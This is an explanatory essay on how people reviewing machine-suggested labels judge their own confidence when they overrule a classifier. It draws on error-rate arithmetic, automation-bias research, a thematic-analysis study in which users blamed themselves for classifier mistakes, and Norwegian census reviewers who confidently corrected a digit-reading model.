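# Correcting machine labels: what overruling a classifier does to people's confidence in their own judgement

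## Correcting a machine's label and judging one's own confidence

In pre-annotation, software assigns a category to each item of data and a person then checks the result. The software may be a classifier, which sorts items into a fixed set of categories, or a language model following written instructions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues mention uses as different as training autonomous vehicles and detecting online misinformation. The main appeal of pre-annotation is that it saves time. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), a study of people marking the grammatical structure of sentences, working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long as correcting a program's first attempt.

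The saving comes with an added decision. Like someone labelling from scratch, a person who checks a machine's label has to decide what the item is. They also have to decide whether their own reading is good enough to replace the machine's, and often never learn whether it was. Beck and colleagues say that earlier research concentrated on technical performance and cost, and that the psychology of people checking machine labels remains poorly understood.

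### The review procedure

Coding means assigning items to categories using a codebook, a written set of rules that defines the categories. The software processes an item, such as a customer's message reading "Finally got through after forty minutes", and proposes a category, such as "complaint". This proposal is the machine label, or suggested label. The person reads the message, decides which category the codebook requires and compares it with the machine label. They then accept the machine label, overrule it by replacing it with their own, or mark the item as uncertain if the project allows that. An annotator is anyone who assigns labels, whether or not they see a machine label. A reviewer is anyone who accepts or changes existing labels.

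This procedure doesn't require people to form their own view before they see the machine's label. Researchers who study advice from software distinguish a concurrent design, in which people see the advice together with the item, from a sequential one, in which they answer first and may then revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 papers on how well people use such advice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and found that 20 used a sequential design and only 4 a concurrent one (some used both). Ordinary label review is concurrent, so much of the advice research describes a somewhat different situation.

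### Two kinds of error

Beck and colleagues measure two kinds of reviewer error. Undercorrection is the share of wrong machine labels that the reviewer leaves in place, and overcorrection is the share of right ones that the reviewer changes. Suppose software labels 1,000 items and gets 900 right. The reviewer fixes 60 of the 100 wrong labels and changes 27 of the 900 right ones.

| | Machine label right | Machine label wrong |
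|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts it | 873 | 40 |
| Reviewer changes it | 27 | 60 |

Undercorrection is 40 out of 100, or 40%. Overcorrection is 27 out of 900, or 3%. Final accuracy is (873 + 60) out of 1,000, or 93.3%, compared with 90% without review.

The two rates are easy to misread because they are percentages of different totals. An overcorrection rate of 3% looks negligible beside 40%, yet the 27 spoiled labels cancel almost half of the 60 repairs, and at 6.7% the review would have produced no net gain in correct labels. The reviewer overruled the machine 87 times and was right 60 times, or about 69%. With more than two categories, a reviewer can also replace one wrong label with another. Beck and colleagues still count such an item as correctly handled, because their formulas use only whether the reviewer marked the machine label as wrong.

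All of this requires an answer key. Projects without one often rely instead on agreement between annotators, meaning how often people who label the same items choose the same label. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement may overstate quality when everyone has seen the same suggestions. This happened to a mild degree in the sentence-marking study, where annotators agreed more when they started from the program's output, but their accuracy against the answer key stayed about the same. The study attributes the higher agreement to the program's influence on their judgements. A reviewer who is reassured by colleagues' matching labels should therefore ask whether those colleagues saw the same machine label.

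### Confidence, behaviour and what people report

Self-confidence here means how likely a person thinks it is that their own label is right. Researchers can measure it for a single item or for a whole task. *Differences in metacognitive functioning between obsessive–compulsive disorder patients and highly compulsive individuals* reports both measures. Participants judged which of two boxes held more dots. On trials without feedback, they rated their chance of being correct from 50% (guessing) to 100%. At the end of each block, they rated their overall performance, also from 50% to 100%.

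People's answers to the two questions can differ. Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019), in *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, had 29 people do easy and difficult versions of the dot task, with or without feedback after each choice. Accuracy averaged 85% on the easy version and 67% on the difficult one. Feedback did not affect accuracy, but people rated themselves lower when they had received none. When offered a bonus for naming the task they had done better on, they picked a difficult task with feedback more often than an easy one without it. The dot task is very different from applying a codebook, but many reviewers also work without feedback, so a low self-rating at the end of a labelling project is weak evidence that the person did badly or felt unsure about many items.

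Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated person who is "80% sure" of each of a hundred labels gets about eighty of them right. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) applied the term to estimates of quantities. They reported that when people gave ranges meant to contain the true value 98% of the time, the value fell outside the range about 30% of the time in most studies. They argued that people seldom notice their own miscalibration because they don't naturally group past judgements by how sure they felt.

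*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, follows earlier work in distinguishing trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. For numerical estimates, it describes a measure called weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the advice. People can't move partway towards a category, so labelling studies tend to count how many suggestions they accept. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), one group of annotators accepted 73% of the suggestions at first and 72% later, and another accepted 68% and then 69%. The study's interpretation is that the annotators remained critical. The rates are compatible with that, but a count of acceptances can't show whether people accepted a label because they agreed with it, because they were unsure, or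 because changing it was more work.

In interviews, people can describe hesitating over an item or blaming themselves for a mismatch, which acceptance rates do not record. But they are recalling the experience afterwards, usually as a whole, so their accounts cannot establish how often they hesitated or how confident they were when they overruled the classifier.

### When a disagreement should prompt doubt

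Some self-doubt is justified, and a short calculation shows when. Take a task with two possible labels. The person, working alone, is right with probability h and the machine with probability m. Assume that their errors are independent, so that knowing the machine erred on an item gives no clue to whether the person did. With two labels, a disagreement means that exactly one party is right. The person is right and the machine wrong with probability h(1 − m), and the reverse holds with probability (1 − h)m. The chance that the person is right, given a disagreement, is therefore

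h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)m].

If a reviewer is right on 85% of all items (h = 0.85) and the machine on 90% (m = 0.90), the probability that the reviewer is right when they disagree is 0.085 / 0.220, or about 39%. The reviewer is probably wrong in such a case and should look again. If the machine is right on only 35% of items (m = 0.35), the probability is 0.5525 / 0.605, or about 91%, so the disagreement should leave the reviewer more confident than before. The probability depends on the reviewer's accuracy relative to the machine's on the items at hand, and is 50% when the two are equally accurate.

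Accuracy on the items at hand matters because reviewers often see only a selection of items. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a workflow for historical documents in which two models label every field, the system accepts the labels that match, and people see only the rest. If two independent models are each 90% accurate on a two-way choice, each is right only half the time on the items where they differ. An accuracy of 35% is below chance for two labels and is more likely with many categories, where two different labels can both be wrong. With ten labels and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the 91% falls to about 80%.

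The formula also uses averages, and a reviewer may know more about a particular item. Someone whose confidence is well calibrated and who is 99% sure of this label has about a 92% chance of being right against the 90% machine. The machine's figure can vary by item too. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) merges a person's label with the probability that a model gives each category. In its example, an image classifier assigns "bear" a probability of 0.86, which drops to 0.78 once the researchers correct the model's overconfidence. Under the two-label formula, a dissenting reviewer with h = 0.85 has a 48% chance of being right if the machine's probability is 0.86 and a 62% chance if it is 0.78, so calibrating the model can change whether the reviewer should defer.

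The weakest assumption is that people and models make mistakes independently. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) makes this assumption for easy items, where human mistakes are rare and look like noise, and acknowledges that the result changes if people and models make mistakes on the same kinds of case. Their mistakes do partly overlap. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023), the fitted line for human accuracy has a small slope, rising from about 68% on images that every model got wrong to about 76% on images that every model got right.

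When a reviewer and a better machine tend to err on the same items, disagreement should worry the reviewer more and agreement should reassure them less. With h = 0.85 and m = 0.90, independence implies that both are wrong on 1.5% of items. If the true figure is 5%, the reviewer's chance of being right in a disagreement drops from 39% to 33%, and the chance that a label is right when both agree drops from about 98% to 94%. Tversky and Kahneman made the related point that overlapping sources of information make people more confident in their predictions but less accurate. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) proves that, in the extreme case where the model already extracts everything the item reveals about its label, the standard Bayesian way of combining the two answers gives the wrong probability, because it treats the person's label as new evidence. The two-label formula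 is the simplest version of that method.

The calculation doesn't apply to a reviewer who has already seen the machine label, because h has to come from unaided work. The reviewer in the table was right on 97% of the items the machine got right and 60% of those it got wrong, so no single h describes them. They overruled 8.7% of the labels and were right in 69% of those cases. An independent annotator with h = 0.85 would have disagreed with 22% of the labels and been right in 39% of those cases. A person who overrules only when strongly convinced would produce this pattern, making fewer but more accurate overrules and leaving 40 errors uncorrected. For such a reviewer, the useful figure is how often their past overrules were right, which a project can measure only by checking a sample against an answer key.

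### Anchoring, automation bias and algorithm aversion

Anchoring, the pull of a first suggested answer on a later judgement, is one of three ideas from psychology that recur in explanations of why reviewers accept or reject machine labels. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen 10 and 45 among people who had seen 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. These participants were estimating a number after seeing an uninformative one, whereas a machine label is a category and usually carries information. Moving towards a label that is right nine times in ten is sensible, so a study of harmful anchoring in labelling has to show that people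 accept wrong labels they would not have chosen unaided.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. In *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, Skitka divided the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where people miss a problem because the software did not flag it, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction despite contrary evidence. Undercorrection is close to a commission error. In one experiment, 80 students flew simulated flights. Those with a monitoring aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while those without one missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of six wrong instructions, although they knew that their gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. They did this despite underrating the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when the true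 figure was 94%, which is a good reason to treat attitudes and behaviour separately.

The evidence on whether warnings help is mixed. The review article *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in experts or novices. Skitka's second experiment mostly supports this. Telling people that they must verify, or displaying the word "Verify", did not reduce errors. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand lowered commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not affect omission errors.

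The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement over a more accurate algorithm. In five studies reported in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people forecast students' success or airline traffic, then choose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's (their own or another person's) would determine their bonus. The model was more accurate in every study, but people who had seen it perform, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

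In the first of those studies, people who had seen neither forecaster perform rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 on a five-point scale, and people who had seen only the model's forecasts rated it at 2.49. Confidence in their own forecasts hardly differed, at 2.70 and 2.60, so losing faith in the model did not make people surer of themselves. Participants gave these ratings for the whole task, after finishing it. Those who watched the model also saw the true outcomes, so they knew when it had erred. A reviewer without an answer key knows only that they disagree with the machine, and has to decide who is wrong.

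## Researchers who blamed themselves for the classifier's mistakes

In *Understanding Interaction with Machine Learning through a Thematic Analysis Coding Assistant*, Milana, Costanza and colleagues (2025) gave 20 people a classifier trained on their own coding, let them use it for about 20 minutes and then interviewed them. The participants had experience of thematic analysis (finding recurring themes in material such as interview transcripts) but none of machine learning. When the classifier's labels differed from theirs, they tended to ask what they themselves had got wrong.

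The evidence consists of software logs of participants' actions and interviews held after the session. Nobody asked participants how confident they were in a particular code when they kept it or overruled the classifier. Unlike in ordinary label review, participants had finished coding before they saw any machine label.

### How the tool works

TACA, the Thematic Analysis Coding Assistant, is a desktop program for interactive machine learning, in which a user repeatedly corrects a model and retrains it. The user first codes a text by hand, groups the codes into themes and imports the result. TACA turns each sentence into a list of 50 numbers by averaging numerical representations of its words. It then trains a classifier on the sentences the user has coded and uses it to propose themes for those the user left uncoded. The classifier consists of ten chains of smaller classifiers, and TACA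 shows a suggestion only when the average of their yes-or-no answers reaches 95%, so all ten have to agree.

On the text page, sentences the user has coded appear in grey and those the classifier suggests appear in blue. Other pages list the most frequent words under each theme, and clicking a word brings up the sentences that contain it. To correct the classifier, the user drags a sentence to another theme or into a bin. Dragging a word moves every sentence that contains it. The user presses a button to retrain the classifier, waits between ten seconds and a few minutes, and looks at the new suggestions.

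TACA also has pages called confusion tables, which are meant to show how well the classifier performs. The program holds back a fifth of the user's coded sentences, has the classifier label them without access to the codes, and compares the two sets of labels. For each theme, it sorts the sentences into four columns.

| Column | User's own coding | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | In the theme | In the theme |
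| False positives | Not in the theme | In the theme |
| False negatives | In the theme | Not in the theme |
| True negatives | Not in the theme | Not in the theme |

In these tables, the user's own coding counts as correct. If a user codes "The waiter forgot our drinks twice" under "service" and the classifier does not, the sentence is a false negative, and by definition the classifier made the mistake. The written instructions explained this to participants, defining false positives as sentences that the model should not have coded in the theme, but did.

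By that standard the classifiers were mediocre. Their F1 scores averaged 0.58 before any correction and ranged from 0.25 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match with the user's coding. The score combines the share of the classifier's labels that match the user's with the share of the user's labels that the classifier finds. Suppose a user put 50 of the held-back sentences under a theme, and the classifier put 40 there, including 26 of the user's 50. The shares are then 65% and 52%, which give an F1 score of about 0.58. This user would find 14 false positives and 24 false negatives in the table for that theme, so a typical participant had many disagreements to explain.

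Half of the participants had at least three years' experience of qualitative analysis, and eight had only one year. Five brought transcripts from their own research, which they had already analysed for publication. The other 15 coded 21 restaurant reviews from *The Guardian*, about 25,000 words in all. The researchers asked them to find four to six themes without a codebook.

### What participants said and did

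Almost every participant treated the false positives and false negatives as a check on their own coding. When an interviewer pointed out sentences that the classifier had put under "privacy" and one postdoctoral researcher had not, she replied that they could be "the stuff that I might have missed". Another had opened the tables expecting to check the classifier, but after comparing its labels with hers, she decided that "I'm the one that's left something out". An economics student said of the false negatives that "the model must have some reasoning", without needing the sentences themselves to persuade him.

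Participants also attributed suggestions that made no sense to their own work. A psychology student said "my themes weren't the clearest", and another participant thought she might have mixed some of the concepts. A postgraduate in digital humanities said, "It probably has to do with some error from my end". Others thought they had coded too little for the tool to learn from. Milana and colleagues report that no participant questioned the model's quality, and that people with more experience of qualitative analysis gave the same kinds of explanation. They connect this with many participants' belief that the model was an outside, objective source of advice, even though most understood that it had learned from their own coding.

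The claim that nobody questioned the model is true only in the sense that no one interviewed explained a bad suggestion by saying that the classifier was badly built. One participant said that many false positives would be a reason to trust the program less and check its choices. Another used the tables to decide how far to trust it. Milana and colleagues also list under self-blame the explanation that a word with several meanings causes confusion, in which the language is at fault at least as much as the person.

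In the logs, participants also corrected the classifier more readily than they changed their own coding. Seventeen of the 20 relabelled something, moving an average of 6.1 keywords and 3.5 single sentences each. They moved 2.0 keywords and 2.4 sentences on the page that listed only the classifier's labels, but 0.7 keywords and no sentences on the page that listed only their own coding. People who spoke at length about their own errors seldom used the tool to fix them. Most of the remaining moves were on a third page that mixed the two kinds of label, so some revisions of their own coding may be hidden there.

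Milana and colleagues had expected participants to relabel and retrain more than they did. Twelve participants retrained the classifier, seven of them only once. Five relabelled something but never retrained, some because they forgot to press the button, and three did neither. Milana and colleagues suggest that participants corrected so little because they considered the classifier's reading at least as good as their own.

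The interviews also suggest more ordinary reasons. Participants worried about throwing away something useful, and one felt that moving a keyword was "too big of a move". Some thought they were moving a single word when they were actually moving every sentence that contained it. The session was also short, and the software was unfamiliar.

These averages should be treated with some caution. The standard deviation for keywords, 9.3, is larger than the mean of 6.1, which suggests that a few people did much of the relabelling. Milana and colleagues also report averages of 8.2 keywords for participants with their own data and 6.2 for the rest. Both are above the overall average of 6.1, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong. They also give the average time on the confusion tables as both 7 minutes 28 seconds and around 6 minutes 30 seconds. The figures still support the broad pattern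 of light use, but they are too inconsistent to compare the two groups of participants.

### Whether the blame was deserved

It was partly reasonable for the participants to blame their own coding, because the classifier's only information about the themes came from them. A vague theme or a handful of examples would give it little information. One student admitted that people might become "more lax" towards the end of the reviews, thinking the AI probably had enough information by then.

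All the participants Milana and colleagues quote on self-blame were in the group that coded restaurant reviews. They had made up their own themes for a text they had no stake in, so they had more reason to suspect their coding than someone whose analysis was ready for publication. But some participants who brought their own research also wondered what they had missed.

But participants could see only some of the possible causes. To keep the tool simple, Milana and colleagues did not tell them about the algorithm or the form in which it received their sentences. Averaging the words of a sentence loses their order, so "The food was good but the service was not" and "The service was good but the food was not" become the same list of numbers. The classifier could not distinguish them, however carefully participants coded.

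Milana and colleagues also decided against a transformer, the type of model that underlies current language models, because they said they would have had to artificially limit its performance to get enough false positives and false negatives for participants to react to. Some of the errors that participants blamed on themselves therefore resulted from the study's design. Training a stronger classifier on the same codes would have helped to separate the causes, because if it had reproduced the participants' coding well, unclear themes could not have been the main obstacle. The researchers did not include this check or relate the F1 scores to what participants said, so it is unknown whether people with the worst classifiers blamed themselves most.

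The previous section's calculation of the chance that a person is right when they disagree with a machine cannot settle the matter either, because it requires an answer key that neither of them wrote. TACA's confusion tables use the participant's coding as the key, so the participant counts as right in every disagreement, and there is no key for the uncoded sentences.

The study's wording may also have encouraged self-doubt. The instructions introduced TACA as a tool that codes sentences "you might have missed", which is almost exactly the phrase the postdoctoral researcher used in her interview. But they also warned that the model might not be very accurate at first, which gave participants a reason to doubt the model as well.

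Milana and colleagues acknowledge that terms such as "false positive" may have made the model look more objective. They cite *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, by Shen, Jin and colleagues, as evidence that non-experts struggle with these terms, but say that most of their own participants clearly understood the tables. This seems to conflict with their report that almost everyone thought the classifier's errors might be their own. Perhaps participants understood the definitions but did not accept that their own coding should be the standard for judging the classifier.

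The interviews raise a similar problem. Milana and colleagues describe the self-blaming explanations as unprompted, but their interview script includes a request for an example of a suggestion that does not make sense, followed by a question about why the model was wrong. That question prompts an explanation, although it does not suggest that the participant is at fault. The team that built the tool also ran the study, so some participants may have found it more polite to criticise themselves than the software.

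The lack of a comparison group is a more serious limitation. To show that people blame themselves because the other party is a machine, a study would need participants who faced the same disagreements with a human colleague. To show that it matters whether people trained the classifier themselves, it would also need participants who received a classifier trained on somebody else's codes. Confidence ratings before and after each disagreement would show whether people who talk about their own errors actually lose confidence. Reviewers at the Census overruled most of the labels they saw and stayed confident, so self-blame is not the only response to a weak classifier.

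Experiments on responsibility do have comparison groups, but their results conflict. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine processing bank loans with either an AI system or a human colleague, then learning that the team had made a morally serious mistake. In the first experiment, with 302 participants, people rated their own responsibility at 47.81 out of 100 when the teammate was an AI and 40.81 when it was human. The gap was about 10 points in two later experiments. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that AI is less autonomous than a person, which leaves responsibility with the human, who could have acted otherwise. They did not preregister the experiments by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plans beforehand.

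Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri (2019), in *Following wrong suggestions*, found the reverse. Their participants imagined buying an unsuitable phone on the advice of either a shop clerk or a website run by an algorithm. Average self-blame was 6.6 out of 10 after the website's advice and 8.4 after the clerk's, but the difference was not statistically significant. When participants imagined looking back a year later, the averages were 6.4 and 8.1, and the difference was just significant. Regret, disappointment and guilt did not differ. The analysis included only 38 of the 85 people recruited, so this is weak evidence.

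People may take more responsibility for a machine's mistakes when they feel in charge of it, which could explain why the two results differ. The phone buyer consulted a website that somebody else had built, whereas the loan officer shared the work with the AI. TACA's participants had supplied the examples that the classifier learned from, so by that reasoning they should have felt even more responsible. This explanation fits all three studies, but none of them tested it. The phone and loan experiments also concern blame for a bad outcome in an imagined story, and a person can accept such blame without losing confidence in their judgement.

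### Whether doubt does harm

Any confidence participants lost may not have harmed their work. In *reflexive* approaches to qualitative research, analysts are supposed to examine how their own background and choices shape what they find, and Milana and colleagues count it as a benefit that TACA prompted this. One researcher saw that some of the classifier's keywords fitted a theme well and asked herself "why didn't I include that?" She remembered that the material came from a phase of the project she had not been focusing on, and noticed that the theme covered more than she had thought. This helped her explain her own decision better, whether or not the classifier was right.

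Jiang, Wade and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting Serendipity*, argue that self-doubt is essential to qualitative research and call uncertainty "a feature rather than a bug". They interviewed 17 qualitative researchers, 13 of them doctoral students, about their methods and the help they would want from a perfect tool. Doubt came up constantly. One anthropology student asked, "Am I drawing connections between things that aren't necessarily connected?" Others felt guilty about not having coded enough, or about departing from the method they were supposed to follow. Yet the interviewees did not want software to remove the uncertainty by doing the interpretation for them.

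The interviews support part of this conclusion better than the rest. Participants clearly wanted to keep control of their analysis, and they described enjoying unexpected discoveries and feeling ownership over their data. They did not describe the doubt as pleasant or useful. They called the work frustrating, and one dreaded starting on the data. Jiang and colleagues infer that doubt is necessary for the discoveries. This is reasonable, since someone certain of a first reading has little reason to look for a second. But it doesn't follow that every kind of doubt helps. Guilt about having too little time to code, for instance, seems unlikely to improve an interpretation.

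The interviewees were also talking about imagined software. Jiang and colleagues did not ask about AI by name, and nobody used an AI tool as part of the study. One postdoctoral researcher objected even to optional suggestions because, once she had seen one, "I can't unsee it". She was worried about anchoring, but the interviews cannot show how often it would happen. Jiang and colleagues point out that human collaborators also influence each other's readings, and that nobody expects researchers to isolate themselves for that reason.

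TACA's participants had a different kind of doubt from the one that Jiang and colleagues defend. Jiang's interviewees were unsure what their data meant and had to return to it to find out. A TACA user who assumes there must be a good reason for the model's label can stop thinking about the sentence. Jiang and colleagues recognise this danger and warn that researchers might let AI settle ambiguous cases that deserve human deliberation. Both papers therefore favour doubt that leads researchers to reread the text and caution against doubt that leads them to defer to the machine.

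Milana and colleagues describe the second danger as a shift towards positivism, by which they mean treating a code as objectively correct or incorrect. Participants spoke about the importance of subjectivity in their analysis, but just as often used words such as "right" and "wrong". Milana and colleagues suspect that the goal of improving accuracy and the labels on the confusion tables encouraged this. Their interview questions about how accurate the suggestions were and why the model was right or wrong may have encouraged it too. The study has no record of how participants talked about coding before they used TACA, so it cannot establish that their views shifted.

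Two later studies of language-model tools suggest that the outcome depends on how people treat the model's output. In *DeTAILS* (2025), researchers using a thematic analysis tool often reflected more on whether the model's output was correct than on their own assumptions. That is probably not the deeper reflection Milana and colleagues hope for. By contrast, the three coders in *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026) treated the AI's codes as provisional and rewrote those that flattened the emotion in teachers' accounts. One praised the time saved but said he remained "the final interpreter of meaning". Neither study measured confidence, and three coders are too few to show that this attitude is common.

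The disagreement about doubt comes partly from a disagreement about whether a researcher's codes should stay the same. Jeyaganthan (2026), in *Co-Refine*, holds that shifting interpretations make an analysis less credible, and presents a tool that checks every coding decision for consistency with earlier ones. Chen, Drouhard and colleagues (2018), in *Using Machine Learning to Support Qualitative Coding in Social Science*, argue that the definition of a category may need to change as researchers see more of the data.

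Someone applying a fixed codebook to thousands of customer messages has good reason to agree with Jeyaganthan, because the counts would be meaningless if the way messages were labelled drifted over time. But if someone is still working out what the categories should be, a warning about inconsistency could discourage them from changing their mind when that is necessary for the analysis. Coding restaurant reviews without a codebook is closer to the second case, which is another reason not to assume that reviewers in ordinary labelling projects would react as TACA's users did.

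### Proposed changes to the tools

Milana and colleagues mainly propose that tools should explain the limits of machine learning, including that classifications are probabilistic. They expect this to make the classifier seem less like an objective judge and so reduce self-blame. They also suggest letting users preview a correction's effects before retraining and return to an earlier version of the model, which might make them more confident about relabelling. For the confusion over keywords, they recommend tutorials and displays that connect each word to its sentences. They would keep something like the confusion tables, because seeing the two sets of labels side by side made participants reflect.

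Explaining the limits of machine learning may discourage that reflection, because users who believe a mismatch is just a statistical error have less reason to ask why they coded the sentence as they did. Milana and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, and their study offers no evidence about it because they left explanations out of TACA to avoid overwhelming participants.

Jiang and colleagues would have the tool suggest less. It would do nothing at first, and later point to passages that the researcher may have overlooked. It would suggest codes only on request, and only after it had processed enough of the researcher's coding in that project. It could also show a coded passage to a collaborator who is likely to disagree. This would protect the researcher's first reading from the machine's influence, but it would lose most of the time that pre-annotation saves.

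Chen and colleagues had already built a related tool, Aeonium, which trains a separate classifier on each of two people's codes and looks for uncoded tweets that the two classifiers confidently label differently. It also shows the tweets on which the two people have already disagreed. The tool is meant to draw attention to ambiguous material, and Chen and colleagues note that people can be confident in a faulty interpretation because they don't know what they are missing. A mismatch in Aeonium suggests that two colleagues read the data differently, so neither has an obvious reason to treat the software as the authority. Four graduate-level researchers tried it in one-hour sessions, and participants reported reflecting more on their own interpretations. Chen and colleagues did not compare Aeonium with another tool and had not studied its use over a longer period.

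There seems to be no published test of whether any of these designs reduces self-blame. *Efficiency with Rigor! A Trustworthy LLM-powered Workflow for Qualitative Data Analysis* (2025) comes closest, comparing MindCoder, a research tool, with the AI coding feature in Atlas.ti, a commercial package. Nine participants said that MindCoder encouraged them to reflect more on the AI's results, and nine found their own modifications more meaningful in it. Seven said the same of Atlas.ti in each case. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the questionnaire asked about reflection on the AI's results, which people could do thoroughly and still blame themselves for the errors they found.

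## Census reviewers who overruled most of the labels they saw

Reviewers at the Norwegian Historical Data Centre, a university unit that digitises old population records, had a narrower job than the people who blamed themselves for a classifier's mistakes when interpreting restaurant reviews and research interviews. They read three handwritten digits and corrected a model that had often misread them. Pedersen, Johansen and colleagues (2024) report in *More Efficient Manual Review of Automatically Transcribed Tabular Data* that seven reviewers changed 62.8% of 90,000 machine labels. In interviews afterwards, reviewers said they were confident in their corrections.

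The researchers recorded what the reviewers typed and how long they took, and interviewed six of them afterwards. They did not measure confidence at the moment a reviewer overruled a label.

### The images and the screen

After the 1950 census, Statistics Norway staff wrote a three-digit occupation code for each person on the census form. *Lessons learned developing and using a machine learning model to automatically transcribe* (Pedersen, Holsbø and colleagues, 2021) describes the model that reads these codes from about 2.3 million scanned images. The model gives each character a confidence score, and the researchers sent an image to a person if any score fell below 65%.

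That rule picked out 82,177 images. The researchers added 2,273 whose label was not a number (such as "t4b"), 10,376 whose code was missing from the official list, and 3,507 whose code was on the list but absent from the model's training data. They used 8,333 of these images for tests and a pilot, which left 90,000. The reviewers therefore saw the model's least reliable output. They didn't have to decide anyone's occupation, because Statistics Norway had already done so.

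Six of the seven reviewers were women employed by the centre. Three were professional transcribers with years of experience, and three were research assistants or students who had never worked with this kind of handwriting. The seventh was Bjørn-Richard Pedersen, the study's lead author. Each had a month to check about 13,000 images.

The reviewing program showed up to 60 images at once, all with the same machine label, displayed at the top of the window. If the label was 531, the reviewer looked for images that showed a different code, typed the correct code beside each, and left the rest alone. Accepting a label took no action, so nobody can tell from the data whether a reviewer checked and approved a label or overlooked it.

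Reviewers could also record doubt. Their instructions followed Histform, which Digitalarkivet's *Abbreviations in searchable censuses* (2017) describes as the registration standard for transcribing census data. *Spesialtegn brukt under registrering* (2017), a transcription guide from the Norwegian genealogy society Slekt og Data, explains the same symbols. Two question marks follow a word that is unclear or illegible, and an @ separates two readings when the transcriber can't tell which is right. A reviewer who typed "182??" read 182 but wasn't sure of it, and one who typed "531@537" thought it could be either. Percent signs enclose text crossed out in the original, so "531 %537%" records a correction on the form, and the reviewer may be quite certain of both numbers.

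### What the reviewers changed

| Outcome | Share of the 90,000 images |
|---|---|
| Reviewer changed the machine label | 62.8% |
| Reviewer accepted the machine label | 31.9% |
| Reviewer used some form of uncertainty symbol | 4.8% |
| Reviewer could not confidently give a label | 0.2% |
| Invalid entry | 0.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues also say that people corrected the model in about 66% of cases. This figure is compatible with the 62.8% figure if it excludes the uncertain and invalid answers, since 62.8 is about 66% of 94.7.

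There was no answer key, and the researchers assumed that reviewers were right whenever they gave a definite code. The number of labels they overruled looks plausible. Pedersen and colleagues had predicted from an earlier test that 55.7% of the labels below the threshold would be wrong, and the review also included thousands of labels that were impossible or not on the official list. But the prediction was rough, because only about 88 of the 3,000 images in the test set would have fallen below the threshold. Even if the total was about right, reviewers could have overruled some correct labels and left some incorrect ones in place.

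Reviewers made some mistakes. Some of the invalid entries are undercorrections, where reviewers left impossible labels such as "5bb" in place. Reviewers also typed 549 different codes, although the official list has only 339. The list is incomplete, so some of the unlisted codes are genuine, but others may be misreadings or typing errors.

### What they said afterwards

Pedersen and his co-author Lars Ailo Bongo interviewed the other six reviewers. Their four prepared questions covered the experience of the task, its difficulties, the program and the effect of being timed. None was about confidence, so the reviewers' remarks about it came in answer to a question on another topic or a follow-up question. The interviewers took notes, and the published account summarises those notes without quoting anyone at length.

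Almost all the reviewers said it was easy to see when a code differed from the machine label, if nothing obscured the code. They were confident in their own relabelling and typically looked over the whole page before moving on. One reviewer worried that the suggested labels might influence her. The study cannot show whether they did, because nobody reviewed the images without the labels.

The reviewers did have doubts about other parts of the work. Most described images they had found hard to code and worried whether they had interpreted the Histform rules correctly. The biggest difficulty was that bad cropping had cut off parts of some codes. Other codes were illegible because someone had written over them, or contained digits too similar to tell apart. The professional transcribers were used to consulting the full page in such cases and missed being able to.

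The professionals also took hard images to colleagues, as they do in their normal work. The less experienced reviewers did not, and some thought the rules of a research project forbade it. This is unfortunate, because a second opinion can show a reviewer whether other people struggle with the image too, which a pair of question marks can't. Pedersen and colleagues recommend encouraging these conversations, but they did not compare the confidence of reviewers who had them with that of reviewers who didn't.

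The interviews may not be fully reliable. Several reviewers thought they had worked more efficiently towards the end, but Pedersen, Johansen and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in the study's preprint, *More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data*, that the program's timing records show no such trend. If reviewers misremembered their speed, they may also have misremembered how sure they felt. They were also talking to colleagues who had developed the model and the reviewing program, so they may have found it awkward to admit serious difficulties.

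### Why their confidence may have held

The study was not designed to explain the reviewers' confidence, so the following explanations are untested.

The most obvious difference from other labelling tasks is that census reviewers could usually find the answer on the form. A reviewer who reads 324 where the machine label is 224 can look at the first digit again. Someone deciding whether a sentence belongs under "privacy" has nothing comparable to check, and may reasonably wonder whether the classifier has detected something they missed.

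Reviewers also had little reason to defer to the model. By the formula for warranted doubt in the first section, a competent reader who disagrees with a model that is right about a third of the time is usually correct. The reviewers could see this without a formula, because some of the labels were combinations of letters and digits that could not be occupation codes. They could also tell the interviewers which numbers the model tended to get wrong. It often confused 1 with 4 and 2 with 8, and it sometimes put the right digits in the wrong order. Repeated errors like these are easier for a reviewer to recognise as the model's.

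Training probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. Only three of the six interviewees were professional transcribers, yet almost all six found visible errors easy to spot.

The uncertainty symbols may also have contributed to reviewers' confidence. A reviewer who can write "531@537" does not have to choose between the two codes and then worry about the choice. When she later says she trusted her corrections, she may be thinking mainly of the images she labeled without a symbol, so we may learn little from her answer about how she felt when an image was hard to read.

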